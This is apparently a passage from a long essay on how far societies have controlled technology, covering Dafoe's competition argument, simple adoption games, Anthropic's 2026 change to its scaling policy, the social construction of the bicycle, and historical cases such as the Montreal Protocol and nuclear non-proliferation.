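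Dafoe explains the pattern with "military–economic adaptationism". A society may ignore a new technology for as long as its neighbours do. If one neighbour adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the others must follow or risk losing land, trade and people. After enough rounds of this, most of the surviving societies have adopted the powerful technologies, even if none of them wanted the resulting world. Dafoe agreed with an older remark that technology merely opens a door, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

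Competition of this kind is one of several layers of selection in his account. Personal tastes and culture decide much of what happens locally, such as which styles of art people take up. Above them, rivalry in war and trade limits which ways of life can last. Above that, the natural environment can destroy a society that beats all its rivals but exhausts its soil.

His main case is Japan, which had largely given up firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, after which a new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. The Japanese had made a real choice, and it lasted more than two centuries, partly because an island is hard to invade, but only until an outside power was able and willing to overrule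 it.

Cases as clear as this are unusual, because wars are rare. Dafoe thinks competition works largely through anticipation. People act before competition arrives, just as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Dafoe acknowledges that a government modernising out of fear of its rivals may look exactly like one modernising out of belief in national greatness.

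Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion hardly shapes its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but said that a warning about losing ground to an adversary can still push a country to reform.

Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that nearly all modern states rely on technology that others invented, so their main choice is how fast to adopt it. They argue that leaders do more to speed adoption when competition between states is stronger, because they want to avoid attack or coercion.

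### Two states and one technology

A simple game shows how people can control every decision and still not control the result. Two states, A and B, can each adopt a powerful technology or forgo it. The scores are invented. A's score is listed first, and higher scores are better.

| | B restrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by holding back. Adopting is better for A in both cases, and B is in the same position. So both adopt and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

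Each government still controls its own decision. A could debate its choice for a year and hold a referendum, but it would still choose only the row, while B chooses the column. If A restrains itself, B's choice determines whether they score 3 each or A scores 1 and B scores 4. In Ashby's terms, B's choice is a disturbance, and A has no response that produces mutual restraint whatever B does. The most A can guarantee itself is a score of 2.

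Together, the two states could reach any outcome in the table. A promise of mutual restraint isn't enough to secure it, because each state would still gain by breaking the promise. An enforceable agreement can remove that gain by changing the scores. Suppose inspectors impose a penalty of 2 points on any state that adopts. Adopting alone then scores 2 instead of 4, and if both adopt, each scores 0. Restraint now scores higher whatever the other state does, by 3 to 2 if the other restrains and by 1 to 0 if it adopts. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the inspectors always caught the offender. If they caught only half of all offenders, the penalty would have to be above 2.

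States can sometimes restrain themselves without the inspectors if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year, and each holds back until the other adopts the technology, then adopts it for good. A state that adopts first gains 1 point in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so restraint is worthwhile as long as each year counts at least half as much as the one before. But this works only if the other state can still retaliate, which it couldn't do if the technology gave the first adopter a decisive and permanent lead.

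### Anthropic's change of policy

A similar problem arose among AI companies in February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks in 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures. The framework's third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

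Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without action by regulators.

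This fits Dafoe's mechanism, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen". It predicted that it would fall behind if it paused, but it didn't pause, so this is a case of anticipated competition. A company that earns money from its models also has an interest in believing that a pause would be pointless.

The change had other causes too. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had moved slowly. It also said that it had introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Acting first had therefore influenced its rivals, at least while the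 cost was reasonable. The company expected later safeguards to be much harder to implement. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security against model theft was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, agree that the collective action problem is real. On balance, they would rather Anthropic honestly change its policy than leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to act on the problem. They doubt that a published report admitting unacceptable risk would have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway.

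Williams and Freund also point out that the old commitment was weaker than it seemed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. Many people still took the commitment as binding, and some lost trust in the company when Anthropic dropped it. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes its own argument, and that it could have made other promises on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Competition doesn't easily explain why a company wouldn't make such a modest promise, though it can explain why one won't promise to stop.

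The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the appendix on competitors and still commits the company to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead, and when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. The second commitment doesn't fit the game above, in which A would adopt even if it knew that B would hold back. If Anthropic means it, the company prefers to restrain itself as long as the others do, but lacks assurance that they will.

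### How much competition settles

Competition rules out some choices but does not force everyone into the same one. The United States and the Soviet Union were fierce rivals, yet they organised property and politics very differently. *No True Scotland*, an essay on premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, argues that there are more viable paths than people naively assume, though their number is limited. Trade and communication were slower in those societies, so its cases may be less relevant to the present.

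One of Dafoe's examples suggests that competition often makes a choice more expensive without ruling it out. Drawing on Hughes, he says Britain kept many small local power systems, which suited its tradition of local democracy, until they became too expensive and it moved to a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, although Parliament had authorised a national grid in 1926. Either way, the British were able to pay extra for decades to keep the system they preferred.

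People may also be able to change the order in which technologies arrive, even if they can't prevent any of them. Dafoe suggests that somebody could have invented the seatbelt before the car, so that it was ready when cars became common. He considers changing the order important for AI safety but difficult, because someone has to find two workable paths and predict where each would lead.

Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, is a likely example. Dafoe cites it as a trend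 that no one person's will can explain, but from the 1990s chipmakers also planned their research to keep up with it.

In the original two-state game, each state does better by adopting, whatever it expects the other to do. Expectations matter if the technology is so dangerous to its owner that adopting alone brings only 2 points instead of 4. A state that adopts then gets 2 points in any case, while a state that holds back gets 3 if the other does the same and 1 if it doesn't. Holding back is the better bet if the other state will probably hold back too, and adopting is better if it probably won't. Two governments that trust each other to hold back will therefore both do so, while two that think the race is inevitable will both adopt, and each will see the other's decision as proof that it was right.

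Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors suggests that this second version may describe some AI companies better than the first. If so, telling everyone that nobody can slow down does harm. Even in the first version, people who are sure that no agreement is possible won't try to negotiate one. Dafoe answers that people who want to change history also need an accurate idea of the obstacles they face, or they will put their effort where it has no lasting effect. He is right about campaigns that ask one state or company to hold back regardless of what its rivals do. By the same reasoning, inspection and enforcement are a better use of that effort.

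### Little control, and an older cause

If Dafoe's mechanism is broadly correct, humanity had only a little collective control over powerful technologies before AI. States and companies made their own decisions, but they usually had no way to make their rivals keep to a shared decision. If that past is the baseline, AI can take away only a little collective control, but a state could still lose the power it had to make its own decisions.

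The cause of the shortage is also older than AI. Competition between groups of people limited what Japan could choose in 1853, and it would still limit governments if every AI company closed tomorrow. AI could make the pressure worse by raising the reward for adopting a technology when the other state doesn't. But a perfectly obedient AI system wouldn't relieve the pressure, because the two states in the game get 2 points each even when their technology does exactly what they want.

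Heilbroner didn't think this condition had to be permanent. He tied technological determinism to a period when markets and science had sped up technical change but the institutions for guiding it were "still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until people built far greater public control over technology than existed in 1967. On his view, the control people have had is a poor measure of the control they could have. In the example of the two states, the baseline for measuring a loss is 2 points each if it is what they had, and 3 if it is what an enforceable agreement could have given them.

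## Social choice in technology without overall control

Rivalry between states helps explain why most countries ended up with railways and rifles. It explains much less about the form a machine takes. The choice of one bicycle design over another, for example, did not affect a country's risk of invasion. In the 1880s makers sold several different machines as bicycles, and few people could have guessed which would last. The bicycle has become the standard example for the social construction of technology (SCOT), the theory that the groups who give a technology its meaning also determine its form and whether it succeeds.

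The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the theory in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). They adapted it from the sociology of science, where researchers try to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. For example, some physicists once believed in N-rays, which don't exist, as well as X-rays, which do. A sociologist who explains the belief in N-rays by the physicists' training and loyalties should look for the same kind of cause for the belief in X-rays, and not just answer that X-rays are real. Similarly, "it worked better" can't fully explain why one design of a machine won, because somebody had to decide what counted as working.

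### Groups, meanings and closure

In SCOT, a relevant social group is a set of people, organised or not, who attach the same meaning to a technology. Users can form such a group, and so can opponents, since the technology means something to them too. Victorian "anti-cyclists", for example, threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. SCOT treats a feature of a design as a problem only if some group sees it as one.

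Groups can see the same object so differently that it is in effect two objects, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretive flexibility. According to the summary in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993), the high-wheeled bicycle was a "macho machine" to young men and a dangerous one to women and elderly men. Each group pushes for a design that solves its own problems, so the design can develop in several directions. Klein and Kleinman (2002) write in *The Social Construction of Technology* that whatever design results, "it could have been different".

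Pinch and Bijker call the end of these arguments closure, after which people take the design for granted. They describe two ways of reaching it. In rhetorical closure, somebody persuades the groups that the problem has gone away, whether or not it has. In closure by redefinition, the groups accept a design as the answer to a different problem than the one it was meant to solve. Klein and Kleinman compare redefinition to a programmer excusing a bug by calling it a feature.

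### From the high-wheeler to the air tyre

The pedals of a high-wheeler turned its front wheel directly, so going further with each turn required a bigger wheel. A wheel 1.5 metres across covered about 4.7 metres per turn. The rider sat almost on top of the wheel and could fly over the handlebars if it hit a stone. According to Pinch and Bijker, the riders were "young men of means and nerve", such as clerks, schoolmasters and dons, who wanted a machine more for sport than transport.

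Custom kept women off the bicycle, and they were expected to ride tricycles instead. In 1885 a magazine told a young woman that riding a bicycle was not sinful in itself and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church on Sunday.

Makers tried many ways of making the bicycle safer. The Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885) were modified high-wheelers, and some such machines went into commercial production. Harry Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 looks much more modern because a chain drove its back wheel. A chain lets a wheel only 70 centimetres across travel as far per turn of the pedals as a high-wheeler, 4.7 metres, by turning just over twice. But the Bicyclette failed commercially. Pinch and Bijker say that it looks like a direct step towards the modern bicycle, and the others like amusing dead ends, only in hindsight.

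Their example of rhetorical closure is an advertisement for the Facile bicycle, which promised almost complete safety although engineers knew that the rider still sat dangerously high and far forward.

Low-wheeled bicycles shook their riders badly on rough roads. In 1888 John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction of Technology*, a set of university course notes, few people liked it. It was ugly and awkward to engineer, and some thought it made a bicycle more likely to slip sideways. Vibration didn't bother sporting cyclists, so they had no use for the tyre until they found that it made them faster. They then accepted it for speed, though Dunlop had designed it for comfort. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy used air tyres to win every British championship for low-wheeled bicycles.

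By 1898, after 19 years of development (by Pinch and Bijker's count), "bicycle" meant a machine with low wheels, a chain-driven back wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. The low wheels and air tyres had made it safe enough for women and elderly men, and the tyres had also made it fast enough for racers.

Physical facts also mattered. Cyclists could decide that speed mattered more than comfort, but agreeing that solid tyres were faster wouldn't have made them so, and anyone could check with a stopwatch. SCOT is more convincing as an account of which tests people cared about than of what those tests showed.

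### Clayton's challenge

Historians of cycling criticized Bijker's account. Nick Clayton, who edited the Veteran-Cycle Club's journal *The Boneshaker*, opened a 1999 conference with a paper called "Of Bicycles, Bijker, and Bunkum". In the published proceedings, *Cycle History 10*, Lessing, van der Plas and Ritchie wrote that Clayton had exposed "many serious historical inaccuracies" in the account, and that they looked forward to an answer.

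Bijker and Pinch replied to Clayton in 2002 with "SCOT Answers, Other Questions", which *SCOT* (2005) lists among their defences of the approach. As the title suggests, they thought a sociologist and a historian of cycling were asking different questions, so correcting the history would not by itself refute the theory.

That is a reasonable defence of SCOT as a method, but it gives less support to the bicycle as evidence. If most buyers had wanted the air tyre for comfort all along, SCOT would lose its best-known example of closure by redefinition. Still, much of the case doesn't depend on the disputed details. Makers offered rival designs at the same time, and riders wanted different things from them.

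Another complaint is that the story neglects manufacturers. In *The Rise of the Coventry Bicycle Industry*, Norcliffe describes how Coventry, short of work, attracted a sewing-machine firm in 1861 with premises and £2,000 of capital. A chance order from Paris later led the firm to make bicycles, and by 1880 the city had 14 makers and was the world's largest centre of the trade. Norcliffe accepts that users matter but thinks inventors normally matter more while an industry is young. Klein and Kleinman note that Bijker's 1995 book gives manufacturers a larger part than the original paper did, and brings in Parliament and advertising.

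### Influence without control

Even if every detail of the bicycle story were right, it would show only that people shaped the bicycle, meaning that they made a difference to how it turned out. To control it, by Chin and colleagues' definition, they would have had to set a goal for it and reliably achieve that goal.

A simple game shows the difference between influence and control. Three people each secretly write down a digit from 0 to 9, and the result is the last digit of the sum. If they write 4, 7 and 5, the sum is 16 and the result is 6. If any one of them had written a different digit, the result would have been different. So each player has a lot of influence, but none of them can aim for a particular result. A player who saw the other two digits before writing could control the result completely. The three could also control it together by agreeing on their digits in advance.

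The bicycle was closer to the secret version of this game. The groups had different aims, and the settled design served them unequally.

| Group | What it wanted | What the settled design gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Young men on high-wheelers | A fast, daring machine for sport | Speed, but on a machine that almost anyone could ride |
| Women and elderly men | A safer machine | Low wheels, with less far to fall |
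| Racing cyclists | Speed | Speed, from a tyre meant for comfort |
| Dunlop | Less vibration | Less vibration, although racers took up the tyre for speed |
| Makers | Sales | Many more customers, but no guarantee that they would buy a particular maker's design |
| Anti-cyclists | Fewer bicycles | Many more bicycles |

Most of these groups got something they wanted, but that isn't enough for control. Women could refuse to buy a high-wheeler, but to get a low bicycle they depended on makers who saw them as possible customers. By 1890 a reviewer at a London cycle show remarked on how many machines the makers had adapted for women.

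Racing cyclists come closer to passing the test. They had a clear goal, tried out equipment and kept whatever was faster, which is a working feedback loop. But they couldn't have obtained Dunlop's tyre before 1888. Each maker controlled its own catalogue, because it could decide what to build each season and change it if it didn't sell. Makers had much less control over which design would win. Lawson, for example, aimed at something close to the eventual winner but couldn't sell it.

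Nobody in 1879 was working towards the final design of 1898 either. Even the Bicyclette had no diamond frame or air tyres. The young men who enjoyed the danger also didn't share the goal of a bicycle that was both safe and fast. Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer a group's goal from its behaviour, so a defender of control might still say that cyclists as a whole wanted such a bicycle and got one. But this goal becomes visible only once the result is known, and Pinch and Bijker warn against reading history backwards in this way.

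Mountain bikes show the difference between shaping and controlling more clearly, because their inventors did have a goal. In the early 1970s, a small group in Marin County, California, wanted bicycles that could survive a race down Mount Tamalpais that dropped 1,300 feet in less than two miles. According to Rosen, they added gears, motorcycle brake levers and fat tyres to the frames of old Schwinn children's bicycles. The result did what they wanted, so they have a better claim to have controlled a design than most people in the history of the bicycle.

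The Marin riders who started the mountain bike did not control how it developed, and most people who bought one got a different design from theirs. Their long, low-angled frame was stable downhill but hard to steer uphill. Riders in the logging country of the American Northwest, who had to get over small logs, needed something more manoeuvrable, and other designers soon produced it. By about 1989 the typical wheelbase had shrunk from 44 inches to 41 or 42, and the front of the frame had become steeper.

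Mountain bikes also reopened a design that had seemed closed for most of a century. Cox (2018), in *Rethinking bicycle histories*, says that popular accounts have taken stabilisation in SCOT to mean that the bicycle stopped developing once the safety bicycle arrived, which Pinch and Bijker did not intend. Norcliffe doubts that closure happens at all in many cases, since a bicycle still means something quite different in China than in the United States.

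### People without a voice

Langdon Winner criticized SCOT in a 1993 article, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He complained that its followers study the origins of technologies and neglect their effects on people. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant. People whom a technology will affect may have no voice in its design, and someone may have shut others out before the debate began.

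Winner's earlier example of the mechanical tomato harvester shows why this matters. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which suited large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and Winner cited an estimate that 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. A study of how engineers and large growers settled the design could be accurate and still barely mention the farmworkers. Winner didn't think anybody had plotted against them, so this is another case in which people shaped a technology without anyone necessarily choosing the whole result.

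SCOT has a partial answer. Under Pinch and Bijker's definition, a group is relevant if the technology has any meaning for it, so farmworkers who feared the harvester would qualify, as the anti-cyclists did. But a sociologist can include people in a study even if they had no influence on the machine. The definition also leaves out people who don't yet know that a technology will affect them.

Winner also charged that SCOT's neutrality between groups leaves it with no basis for judging technologies good or bad. Eduard Aibar replied in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* that this misunderstands both the relativism involved and how judgement relates to action, though he admitted that he had no time to argue the point fully. His reply seems right at least about method. A historian can study how the harvester came about without assuming it was progress, and still conclude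 that the farmworkers deserved better.

### Unequal power

Klein and Kleinman want to keep SCOT but add what it leaves out. They say it implicitly assumes that groups are equal and all present when the design takes shape. Stewart Russell had made a similar objection in 1986. Pinch and Bijker replied in *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology* that they had no serious quarrel with his general approach, which drew on Marxist studies of work. But they said they had set out to review research that took the content of technology seriously.

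Part of the problem is how researchers find the groups. Bijker recommends a snowball method, asking a few participants who else matters, then asking those people, and so on. Klein and Kleinman point out that this can miss anyone the participants have shut out or never thought of. The method would find rival makers, but it could miss people who never went near a workshop or a showroom.

Klein and Kleinman also think SCOT describes winners without explaining why they won. For example, Bijker attributes the Edison Company's strong position in electric lighting to its patents, but he doesn't ask why some companies can defend a patent in court and others can't. They propose studying social structures, which they define as formal and informal "rules of play" that give some people more resources and opportunities than others. Patent law is a formal rule. Ronald Kline and Pinch describe an informal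 one in their study of American farms. Because people regarded men as the technical experts, men adapted cars to power other machines, while women only drove them.

Rosen observes that women and elderly men made up over half the adult population, yet Pinch and Bijker, in their account of the bicycle, don't say how many of them cycled or which classes they came from. Without that information, readers can't tell whether bicycle makers were responding to women in general or only to those with money to spend.

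According to *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, Bijker answered such criticism with the idea of a technological frame, the set of goals, theories, rules of thumb and tests that a group shares. A frame makes some designs easy to think of and others nearly unthinkable. Klein and Kleinman welcome the idea as a first step but find its treatment of power vague. In *Critical Constructivism*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg goes further in the same direction by combining case studies of particular designs with political criticism of technological society as a whole.

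Power can bring some groups closer to control than others. A company that can use a patent to keep a rival off the market is closer to it than a customer who merely prefers another lamp. But Klein and Kleinman acknowledge that structures are themselves social constructs, and nobody need have designed them as a whole. Powerful groups can have far more influence than anyone else without controlling the result.

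### An open outcome that nobody controls

The bicycle example therefore gives little support to the view that humanity used to steer its technology, and it fits the critics' premise that nobody controls technology's course. That premise doesn't imply that the course must be fixed, though people sometimes draw this conclusion. In the game with three players, nobody controls the last digit, yet all ten results are possible.

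Even if no government or company is in charge of AI, its course isn't necessarily fixed. It would be fixed only if everyone involved were bound to act in much the same way, or if it made no difference when they didn't. The history of the bicycle makes either hard to believe about the form AI takes, meaning what developers build it to do, whose complaints they treat as faults, and which tests it has to pass before people say it works. If racers had judged tyres by comfort, or makers had seen no market among women, the standard bicycle might well have been different.

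The bicycle is much weaker evidence that societies can choose whether AI arrives at all. SCOT's case studies mostly follow designs competing to become the standard version of something, and by the 1890s some kind of bicycle was probably coming whatever any one group did. A country also lost little by choosing a slower bicycle. Where rivals can punish a society for holding back, as Dafoe describes, it may have far less choice about whether to adopt a technology than about the technology's details.

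In the baseline, then, people had real influence over technology, but it was spread unequally among many groups. They can lose this influence even if nobody ever had overall control. Women affected the design of the bicycle largely because makers hoped to sell to them. If makers could have prospered without selling to women, they would have had little reason to build the safe bicycle women wanted.

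## How far societies have steered or refused technologies

Governments, scientists and voters have sometimes tried to decide the course of a technology, as nobody did with the bicycle in the 1880s. Their record is the most direct test of the claim that nobody has ever steered a technology.

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge gave a reason to expect societies to control technologies poorly. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about the harm it will do to justify controlling it. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". Leaded petrol is a good example of this dilemma. It went on sale in 1923, and the findings of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, gave regulators a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. By the time other scientists established how much harm lead did, most of the world's cars were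 running on leaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Collingridge also proposed an answer to his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that it gets much less attention than the dilemma itself. Since people can't tell in advance which decisions will turn out badly, he thought they should prefer decisions they can correct. He recommended keeping several options open, building in small units and not spending large sums on equipment with only one use.

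In an invented example, a country expects to need ten units of new electricity supply but may need only five. One large power station costs 100, paid in advance. Ten small ones cost 12 each, and the country can build them one at a time. If it needs all ten, the small stations cost 120, or 20 more than the large one. If it needs five, they cost 60, or 40 less. The small stations are therefore cheaper on average if the chance of needing only five is above one in three. Collingridge warned that planners may never notice they have built too much, because if consumers use the extra supply, the generous forecast will seem to have been right.

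*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that history refutes the strict reading of the dilemma, which implies that nobody can ever control a technology's risks. People need knowledge of a risk and the capacity to act on it, and they sometimes have both early enough. For example, even if a new engine burns fuel in an entirely new way, chemists already know what its exhaust gases do. People can also make up for poor knowledge with strong controls, as airlines do with backup systems and constant inspection.

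### Choosing the cases

Examples can support almost any view of how well people control technology, from the machine gun and the hydrogen bomb for pessimists to the treaty that saved the ozone layer for optimists. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has collected cases in which people delayed, refused or abandoned a technology. He describes several dozen in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He has put the full list at about 160 candidates, many of which still needed analysis.

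Not all delayed or abandoned technologies are cases of control. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Nobody intended either delay. Engineers gave up on other machines because they thought the machines wouldn't work or would cost too much. Those were decisions, but they are weak evidence about whether people can refuse something they badly want.

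Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish, but he thinks people are more likely to underestimate restraint than to exaggerate it. Weapons that states rejected are less well remembered than those they built, and people may assume afterwards that a rejected technology could never have worked. In *No True Scotland* he describes another way to protect a theory from the evidence, which is to count only societies with certain inventions as real technological civilisations, so that all such civilisations have those inventions by definition.

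His collection still can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it doesn't include the attempts that failed. A fairer test has to include some failures and ask the same questions about every case: who decided, what they wanted, how far they got it and for how long, and what rivals they faced. Six well-known cases include some failed attempts, but they are not a random sample. All of them are famous because somebody tried to steer the technology, and most technologies arrive without anyone trying to steer them.

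### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. In 1979 the American writer Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* that the country then gave them up. On his account, the Tokugawa shoguns began licensing gunmaking in 1607 and ordered fewer and fewer guns, partly because a peasant with a gun could kill a samurai who had trained all his life with a sword. Maas lists this as a 250-year firearms ban.

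Historians of Japan have disputed the claim that the country banned guns or forgot about them. In 2009, David Howell showed that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them against the boar and deer that ate their crops. The authorities registered these guns and limited their use, and samurai kept up schools of gunnery.

The shoguns' achievement was narrower than Perrin thought, but it was still control. They wanted to prevent armed challenges to their rule, and after they put down the Shimabara rebellion in 1638, Japan had no large war for more than two centuries. The gun laws don't fully explain this peace, because the shoguns also held the great lords' families hostage in the capital. They also had no foreign rival close enough to exploit their neglect of new weapons. By the time American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's guns were far out of date.

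### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to give a human gut bacterium genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in animals. Colleagues objected, and he dropped the plan. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the signers.

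As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter safety rules for experiments estimated to be riskier. They kept a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

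The scientists wanted time to assess a danger, and they got about seven months. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes their success to the strength of the controls available. A few public agencies paid for most of the research, and the scientists involved knew one another. But according to the same article, nobody could really calculate the risk, the assessment may have been closer to a ritual than a well-founded judgement, and the world may simply have been lucky.

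Rivalry was also fairly mild. Researchers competed for discoveries, but Genentech, the first company to build a business on the new methods, started only in 1976. States competing in secret behaved differently. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972, but the treaty had no inspectors, and the country then built a huge programme that used genetic engineering to develop such weapons.

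### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap and stable, in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would break down the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. This looked like Collingridge's dilemma again, because a large industry already depended on CFCs. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, but world production continued, and producers disputed the science.

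British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments soon agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. Every UN member state has joined the protocol, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals covered by the original controls. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

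Of the six cases, this is the clearest success of deliberate steering. Governments set a goal, measured progress and changed the rules when the first ones proved too weak. The protocol lets its members tighten the timetable without ratifying a new treaty each time, which is the kind of correctable decision Collingridge recommended. Members needed this flexibility again when some of the replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 they agreed to cut those too.

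Rivalry could have wrecked the Montreal Protocol, since a country that stayed out might have taken over the CFC market. The protocol therefore restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and richer members paid poorer ones to convert their factories. DuPont, the largest producer, was also well placed to sell the replacements. Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell quickly.

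### Nuclear weapons after the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected inspections and punishments that it couldn't veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons.

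Governments had more success with the smaller goal of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and today nine countries have nuclear weapons. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Only ten states have built a bomb by themselves, so if each programme belonged to a different country, about seven in ten stopped before producing one. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

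Here too, the treaty is only part of the explanation. Some countries gave up trying to build a bomb because the United States promised to protect them, or threatened to stop doing so. Others lacked the money or skill, though Sweden and South Korea, which also gave up, could probably have built one if they had persisted. Making bomb material also takes large, unusual plants, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. Even so, Iraq hid much of its programme from them until after the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

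People partly controlled nuclear weapons even under fierce rivalry. For more than half a century they limited how many countries had them, but they never achieved Baruch's goal of a world without them.

### Nuclear power

Collingridge thought nuclear power best illustrated his dilemma. A reactor takes many years and a lot of money to build and needs its own specialised industry, so a country that changes its mind loses a great deal.

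Several countries have rejected nuclear power after building reactors. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in November 1978 voters decided by 50.5% to 49.5% not to switch it on, and it never ran. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, although nuclear power had supplied more than a fifth of its electricity in 2010. France started a large reactor-building programme in 1974 and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. France and Germany had much the same scientific knowledge and traded in the same markets, but they made opposite choices and carried them out.

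Both choices were expensive, and neither was entirely stable. German governments decided to phase out nuclear power, then to delay the phase-out, then to go ahead with it. Swedes voted in 1980 for a gradual exit, which later governments abandoned. But choosing a different source of electricity didn't expose a country to invasion by a rival, so voters could decide how much they were willing to pay.

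Countries that kept nuclear power also aimed to run it safely. *Social Control of Technological Risks* judges that they have largely succeeded, because few organisations run reactors and all of them expect strict precautions. It puts the deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at about 35 soon afterwards and a projected 4,000 later from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. These figures count against the fear of mass death, but they don't address Collingridge's complaint about cost and inflexibility. The article also acknowledges that radioactive waste and the diversion of nuclear material to weapons remain serious problems.

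### Cloning and edited embryos

When Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many people expected a cloned child within a few years. Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, with 84 countries in favor and 34 opposed. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, scientists have not verified the birth of any cloned child.

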